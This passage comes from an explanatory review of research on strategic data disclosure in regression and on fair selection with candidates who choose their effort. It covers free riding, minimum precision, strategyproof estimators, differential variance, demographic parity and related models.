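The linear case also reveals a gap in Gast and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which they state for all convex costs. In the example with c = 0.01, any way of dividing a total precision of 10 among the participants is an equilibrium. Roussillon and colleagues claim uniqueness only for strictly convex costs, which exclude linear ones. For costs that are convex but not strictly so, they prove that every equilibrium has the same estimation cost.

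The results on large populations can hold even when people's costs differ. Roussillon and colleagues require a finite set of possible features, varied enough to make the regression possible. Multiplying a precision by a must multiply its cost by between a^p_min and a^p_max, and nobody's costs may be arbitrarily small or large. If p_min = 2, p_max = 3 and q = 1, the variance shrinks at a rate between n^(−1/3) and n^(−5/9). The faster rate is doubtful, because it exceeds the n^(−1/2) for a population in which everyone has p = 3. Roussillon and colleagues don't know whether such fast rates can occur or whether their proof is too loose.

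### Who contributes

Linear costs have one attractive consequence. Roussillon and colleagues prove that, with such costs, people divide the total precision among the possible features exactly as an optimal design would. Optimal design is a branch of statistics in which an analyst chooses which kinds of people to measure so as to learn the most from a fixed amount of data. To estimate a straight-line relationship between age and blood pressure, for example, the best choice is to measure only the youngest and the oldest people. With linear costs, those two groups would provide all the precision, and everyone in between would benefit without contributing any.

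With costs like λ^p, where p is above 1, everyone contributes some precision, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. The total precision is then larger in a big population, but it is no longer ideally distributed. In one of the paper's calculations, which fits a cubic curve, people at the midpoint of the range provide the most precision when p is 1.2 or 3, although an optimal design would not measure them at all.

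### When least squares is not the best estimator

Aitken's theorem assumes fixed precisions, but in this game they depend on the estimator, so a worse estimator might lead people to send more precise data. Generalized least squares gives the most accurate equilibrium if everyone's disclosure cost has the form r_i λ^p with the same p, even if r_i differs from person to person, but not always if p differs. Theorem 6 of the 2013 paper stated that the result held for all cost functions, which Gast and colleagues corrected in 2019.

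Their counterexample has two people with the same features and disclosure costs of λ^1.01 and λ^20. Under least squares, the first person contributes a precision of only about 0.15, and the second about 0.85. Now suppose the analyst shifts the weights slightly, adding √δ to one answer's weight and subtracting it from the other's. The variance becomes

1/(λ_1 + λ_2) + δ/λ_1 + δ/λ_2.

For any given data, this estimator is worse. But the term δ/λ_1 is large when λ_1 is small, so the first person now has more to gain from being precise. With δ = 0.012, their precision rises to about 0.26 while the other person's barely changes, and the variance ends up about 3% lower than under least squares. (The precisions here are calculated from the paper's parameters.)

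To get this benefit, the analyst has to announce the worse estimator in advance and stick to it. Once participants have submitted their data, least squares would be more accurate, so those who expect the analyst to switch to it have no reason to make their data more precise.

The gain is small in the paper's examples. In one with four people and exponents of 1.01 and 1.1, the variance falls only from 0.9955 to 0.9950. Gast and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium estimation cost under least squares is at most 1 + q times that of any alternative estimator they consider, so at most double when q = 1. These alternatives differ from least squares by an amount that does not depend on the precisions people choose. Roussillon and colleagues point out that a gain limited to a constant factor cannot fix the slow convergence in large populations.

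### Setting a minimum precision

Chessa and colleagues propose a remedy that costs no money. The analyst announces a minimum precision η, and each person must either meet it or give no data. Suppose 1,000 people have the costs in the free-riding example, where each would choose a precision of 0.01 without a minimum. The highest minimum they would all meet is about 0.0126. At that level, each person's disclosure cost is about 0.00008. Dropping out would save that amount but raise the variance by just as much, so each person is just willing to stay.

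The rule lowers the variance from 0.1 to 0.079. It reduces the variance by the same factor in any large population with these costs, so the variance still shrinks only like n^(−1/3). For costs of cλ^p, the factor approaches p^(1/(p+1)), which is at most about 1.32. The theorem excludes linear costs, where free riding is worst, and the same calculation for them gives a gain that disappears as the population grows.

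If people differ in how much they value privacy, the analyst can still improve the estimate by setting a minimum precision that even the most reluctant person accepts. To find that minimum, the analyst must know how much they value privacy. The effect of a minimum also depends on whether people choose their precision when they decide to take part or after they see who has joined. In the second case, a low minimum can drive some of them away, because they expect the others to make up part of the loss.

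### Paying for precision

Most other research on people who choose the quality of their data assumes that the analyst pays them. In the free-riding example, a payment of about 0.1 per unit of precision would lead each of the 1,000 people to choose a precision of 0.1, the best level for the group. The analyst would pay about 10 in total, and the group's combined loss from reduced privacy and estimation error would fall from 100 to 15. But someone has to provide the money, and Chessa and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 25% of people would accept money for personal information. Roussillon and colleagues also warn that people rewarded for precision may claim more than they deliver. Ordinary least squares ignores claimed precision and converges at the same rates, but a single person who is very reluctant to disclose data can then ruin the estimate.

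Researchers at FairPlay, including Loiseau, have since worked on how to value datasets, often with the Shapley value, which averages how much a dataset adds to every possible group of the others. *DU-Shapley* (2023) approximates it for I datasets with I terms instead of 2^I. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dataset's value typically shrinks like (log I)/I as the number of datasets grows. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) examines how much such values depend on the analyst's measure of success. All three papers are about valuing existing data and don't model how people would change their data in response.

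### Adding noise and lying

People in Loiseau's model add noise that averages to zero, so they make the estimate less reliable but don't push it in a chosen direction. A separate literature studies people who misreport to shift the result. The people in these models want the fitted line to pass close to their own true value and don't care how accurate it is elsewhere. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018), by Chen, Podimata, Procaccia and Shah, gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which predicts demand partly from what store managers tell it.

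Suppose three managers privately think the right delivery is 10, 20 and 60 boxes respectively, and the chain will send every shop the same number. If the chain takes the average of honest reports, it sends 30. The second manager can bring that down to exactly 20 by reporting −10, or closer to 20 by reporting 0 if negative numbers aren't allowed. If the chain takes the median instead, it sends 20, and nobody can gain by lying. The first manager, for example, could change the median only by reporting more than 20, which would move it further from 10.

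A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, is strategyproof, and Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia showed in 2010 that regression based on absolute errors can be too. Chen and colleagues found a wider family of strategyproof rules that work with any number of features.

In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah (2020) instead study what happens if the analyst keeps an ordinary method and people lie. Suppose the chain averages the managers' reports, which must be from 0 to 100. If the first two managers report 0 and the third reports 100, each shop gets 33.3 boxes, and no manager can do better by changing their report. Hossain and Shah prove that least squares and many related methods always have an equilibrium of this kind, and that all equilibria of a given method produce the same fitted line.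 They also show that some strategyproof rule would produce that line from honest reports.

Like Loiseau, they keep the estimator and study the equilibrium. But strategyproof rules do not solve the free-riding problem, because the analyst in Loiseau's game already knows how noisy each answer is, and nobody is trying to move the estimate towards their own value. People still add too much noise, even when they are honest about how much they add.

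### Do people weigh privacy this way?

The regression papers support their claims with proofs and numerical examples, not experiments on people. The convergence rates depend heavily on the shape of the disclosure cost, which is hard to measure. Chessa and colleagues note that people say they value their privacy highly when asked hypothetical questions, but in experiments they give up real data for small discounts or free services. An analyst who estimated disclosure costs from a survey might therefore expect much noisier data than people would provide.

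People's concern about privacy may depend on the choices they have, which is a harder problem for the model. Chessa and colleagues cite laboratory and online experiments in which giving people more control over their information made them less worried and more willing to make risky disclosures. In the game, the disclosure cost of a given precision is the same whatever other options the analyst offers. If this assumption is wrong, a minimum precision could change how people feel about answering at all, and the analyst could not calculate the highest workable minimum from people's disclosure costs before the rule.

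## Selecting candidates who adjust their effort

Loiseau's third model is about candidates who choose how hard to work before competing for a fixed number of places, and about which groups get those places. When a university has only 500 places, candidates who work harder raise the standard for everyone else, whereas a lender can accept every applicant who meets its criteria.

### When quality is fixed

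Loiseau first studied candidates who cannot change their quality. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) assume that two groups are equally good but that the selector judges one less precisely. This difference in precision is called differential variance, and it can come from inexperience. In France, for example, only one woman ran a top-40 company between 2016 and 2020, so recruiters had little practice judging women for such jobs.

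The outcome depends on the selector. A group-oblivious selector ranks candidates by the raw estimates of their quality. A Bayesian selector knows how noisy each estimate is and ranks candidates by their expected quality, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average quality of 0 and a variance of 1. The selector observes quality exactly in one group and with noise of variance 3 in the other, and can select 23.4% of all candidates.

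| How the selector chooses | Low-noise candidates who get a place | High-noise candidates who get a place | Average quality of successful candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.89 |
| Same rate for both groups | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0.98 |
| Highest expected quality (Bayesian) | 30.9% | 15.9% | 1.01 |

Noise produces extreme estimates, so a ranking by raw estimates favours the high-noise group. The Bayesian selector divides each high-noise estimate by 4, which leaves few of those candidates with high estimates. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues compare the two selectors in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, assuming that the groups are equally good and the estimates are unbiased. When fewer than half of the candidates are selected, the Bayesian selector under-selects the high-noise group, and the group-oblivious selector,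 which uses raw estimates, under-selects the low-noise group. Both results reverse when more than half are selected.

The middle row of the table shows demographic parity, which requires the selector to take candidates from every group at the same rate. Demographic parity improves selection quality compared with the group-oblivious selector, so fairness and quality do not conflict in that case. It cannot improve on the Bayesian selector, who already makes the best possible use of the information.

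### The contest

*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who can influence their own quality. A candidate from group G chooses an effort m at a cost of C_G m²/2, and their quality then follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance η². The selector observes this quality with noise of variance σ̂_G² and picks the fraction α of candidates with the highest expected quality. Each selected candidate receives a reward S.

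The selector also knows how much effort each candidate made, for instance from the courses they took. It therefore judges candidates by a weighted average of their effort and the noisy estimate, and gives effort more weight when the estimate is noisier. This judgement has mean m and variance

σ̃_G² = η⁴/(η² + σ̂_G²).

More noise in the observation makes σ̃_G smaller, so high-noise candidates can predict the selector's judgement better from their own effort.

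If the selector accepts everyone whose expected quality is at least θ, a candidate's payoff is

S Φ((m − θ)/σ̃_G) − C_G m²/2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the best response, a little more effort raises the expected reward by exactly as much as it costs:

(S/σ̃_G) φ((m − θ)/σ̃_G) = C_G m,

where φ is the standard normal density.

If S is below about 4.1 C_G σ̃_G², this equation has only one solution. With larger rewards it can have three. Two of them, a high effort and a low effort, are each better than any nearby effort, and the third lies between them and is worse than both. The high effort rises with θ until θ reaches what Emelianov and colleagues call the dropout threshold, where the high and low efforts are equally good for the candidate. Above this threshold, candidates make almost no effort. For large rewards, the threshold is close to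 √(2S/C_G), the effort whose cost equals the whole reward.

The game has only one Nash equilibrium. When θ rises by one point, candidates either raise their effort by less than a point or reduce it. The share who pass therefore falls as θ rises, and only one value of θ fills exactly the available places. At a dropout threshold, the share falls suddenly. If α lies within that drop, some members of the group make the high effort and the others the low one, in whatever proportion fills the places.

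### Large rewards and equal costs

In one of the paper's numerical cases, the reward is 10, both groups have a cost coefficient of 1, and each makes up half of the population. The selector has places for 10% of candidates. The standard deviation σ̃ is 0.1 for the high-noise group and 1 for the low-noise group, as would happen if η were 1 and the selector observed the low-noise group perfectly and the high-noise group with a noise standard deviation of about 10. These parameters give dropout thresholds of about 4.22 for the high-noise group and 3.22 for the low-noise group.

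The equilibrium threshold is 4.22. About a fifth of the high-noise candidates make an effort of 4.43, which reduces their payoff by 9.8 and gives them a 98% chance of the reward. The rest make almost no effort and do equally well, since the expected gain from competing is about zero. A low-noise candidate who made the same effort would have only a 58% chance, because the selector's judgement of them depends more on how well they happen to perform. They would lose about 4 on average, so low-noise candidates give up and get almost no places.

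Emelianov and colleagues prove that, with equal costs and a large enough reward, the low-noise group is always under-represented. A Bayesian selector does the opposite when quality is fixed. As the reward grows, the low-noise group's share of the places falls to zero if the high-noise group is big enough to fill them all. If there were places for 60% of candidates instead of 10%, nearly all of the high-noise group would get in, along with a fifth of the low-noise group.

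The result seems odd because one would expect people whom the selector knows well to have an advantage. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that these people usually do have one in practice, because effort tends to be harder for the high-noise group.

### Unequal costs and small rewards

The cost of effort may differ between groups because some families can pay for preparatory courses and others cannot. Since the dropout threshold is close to √(2S/C_G), a difference in costs creates a gap between the groups' thresholds that grows with the reward S. When the reward is large enough, this gap outweighs any effect of noise, and the group with the higher cost is under-represented, whichever group the selector observes more noisily.

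The reward may have to be very large for this to happen. Suppose the high-noise group's cost coefficient in the numerical case rises from 1 to 1.5. With a reward of 10, its dropout threshold is about 3.41, above the low-noise group's 3.22, so it still takes nearly all the places. With a reward of 100, its threshold is about 11.3, below the low-noise group's 12.2, so the low-noise group takes nearly all the places.

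When the reward is small, effort matters less, and the high-noise group is under-represented if α is small enough, as it is when quality is fixed. For the smallest reward in the paper's simulations, S = 1, with σ̃ equal to 0.6 and 1 and equal costs, the formula gives a cutoff of about 29%, compared with 50% when quality is fixed. If α is between about 16% and 29%, high-noise candidates work harder than the others but are still less likely to get a place.

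### What demographic parity does to effort and quality

Under demographic parity, candidates compete only with members of their own group. In the numerical case with equal costs, the low-noise group's average effort rises from almost zero to about 0.57, while the high-noise group's falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The average quality of successful candidates falls by about 3%, but this loss disappears as the reward grows.

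Parity can raise quality when costs differ between groups. Suppose the reward is 200 and the cost coefficient is 1 for an advantaged group, which makes up 20% of the population, and 4 for everyone else. The dropout thresholds are then close to 20 and 10, respectively. There are places for 60% of the population.

Without parity, the advantaged group cannot fill all the places, so the threshold settles at 10, where the other candidates are just willing to compete. Every advantaged candidate makes an effort of 10, because more would be pointless, and half of the others do the same. With parity, advantaged candidates have to compete with one another, so 60% of them make an effort of 20, while 60% of the others make an effort of 10. Average effort rises from 10 to 12 in the advantaged group and from 5 to 6 in the other, and the average quality of successful candidates rises from 10 to 12.

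The unconstrained selector makes the best choice from the available candidates, but it takes their efforts as given. Least squares has the same weakness in Loiseau's regression game, because it takes people's precisions as given.

Parity lowers quality if the advantaged group is large enough to fill all the places. With places for only 10% of candidates in the same example, advantaged candidates would compete among themselves even without parity, and average quality would be 20, compared with 12 under parity. Emelianov and colleagues show that quality without parity is at most twice the quality with it if the low-noise group has the lower costs and is the majority. Their formula gives a general limit of 1/p on this ratio, where p is the advantaged group's share of the population. If that group is a small minority, parity could therefore reduce quality by much more than half.

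With large rewards, parity always makes the previously under-represented group work harder, but other kinds of affirmative action can reduce effort. In a two-player contest that Schotter and Weigelt studied in 1992, a bonus for the disadvantaged player improved that player's chances but led both players to put in less effort.

### How far to trust the equilibrium

Candidates may never reach the equilibrium. Emelianov and colleagues simulated repeated selection, such as yearly university admissions, in which candidates best respond each round to the previous one. Both groups work harder each round until one drops out. The other carries on until it drops out too, and then the cycle repeats. Over a cycle, both groups work much harder on average than they would at equilibrium. If candidates instead respond to the average of all past rounds, average effort settles at the equilibrium level.

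All the evidence comes from theory and simulation, and the model uses a quadratic cost for convenience. If cost grew like m^d, with a different power d for each group, Emelianov and colleagues expect that the group with the higher power would drop out first, regardless of the cost coefficients and the noise. They expect similar results with more than two groups, where costs would decide the order and noise would matter only between groups with equal costs.

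A more important assumption is that effort really improves candidates. If they spent it on tricks that raised only their test scores, parity could make them work harder without making them any better. In that case, a decision-maker can sometimes reduce unfairness and manipulation together. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives an example in which the decision-maker does this by adjusting its own preferences, with only a slight loss to itself.

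### Advice for policy-makers

Emelianov and colleagues advise policy-makers considering a fairness rule to look first at the candidates' costs and at how the selector currently chooses. The selection method matters because the role of noise reverses if the selector cannot see effort and ranks candidates by raw estimates. High-noise candidates then face the less predictable judgement. The table shows which group is under-represented in each case.

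| Situation | Bayesian selector | Selector who ranks by raw estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality, few places | High-noise | Low-noise |
| Small reward, few places | High-noise | Low-noise |
| Large reward, equal costs | Low-noise | High-noise |
| Large reward, unequal costs | Group with costlier effort | Group with costlier effort |

In their work on fixed qualities, Emelianov and colleagues argue that the two selectors should be fairly easy to tell apart, since only the Bayesian one considers a candidate's group. The costs of effort are harder to establish because they include everything that makes effort more difficult for some people than for others.

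### Other research on unequal groups

The contest paper incorrectly states that earlier research on strategic classification did not investigate discrimination. Milli and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had already shown that the social burden can be greater for a disadvantaged group. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), whom it does not cite, made unequal costs the main subject of *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*.

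Hu and colleagues study a learner who has to apply the same classifier to two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. In the standard model's lending example, applicants with scores of 50 or more are qualified. If advantaged applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points and the others by only 10, the right threshold is 70 for the first group and 60 for the second. At any threshold in between, the lender wrongly accepts some advantaged applicants and wrongly rejects some disadvantaged ones. Hu and colleagues prove that errors of this kind occur whenever it is harder for one group to change its features.

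They also found that subsidies can backfire. Suppose the disadvantaged group is larger, so the lender sets the threshold at 60. If a subsidy halves that group's costs, its members can also move 20 points, and the lender can eliminate its errors by raising the threshold to 70. The same disadvantaged applicants get in, but most of those who start below 70 now pay more. Someone who starts at 60 used to get in without spending anything and now spends half of what acceptance is worth. Advantaged applicants are also worse off, so only the lender gains.

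The contest adds competition for places and differential variance to this work. Liu, Garg and Borgs also studied competition in 2022, under the name strategic ranking. As Emelianov and colleagues describe that model, each person starts with a latent rank and can improve their score through effort, and the designer chooses how rewards depend on the final ranking, possibly with some randomness. Liu and colleagues examine how the gap in welfare between two groups depends on the number of places. The contest has no initial ranking, which makes it simpler and allows exact results about costs and noise.

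Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, consider groups that have the same abilities and costs but expect different benefits from a place, for instance because women expect lower pay. The selector observes merit perfectly. Their main example has two groups of equal size and places for 10% of candidates. One group's valuations of a place are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other's are scaled down by a factor ρ. If ρ is 0.9, the second group gets places at only about 36% of the first group's rate. If ρ is below 0.8, the second group stops competing altogether. The second group reaches 80% of the first group's rate, a common legal benchmark for hiring, only if ρ is at least 0.976.

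The same would happen in Loiseau's contest, where a group that valued a place half as much would behave exactly like one with twice the cost coefficient. A policy-maker who measured only the cost of preparation could therefore miss why a group had stopped trying. Celis and colleagues suggest either raising the value of a place for the group that expects less from it, for example through affordable childcare, or offering more places. In their example with ρ = 0.8, the selector would have to accept half of all candidates to reach the 80% benchmark.
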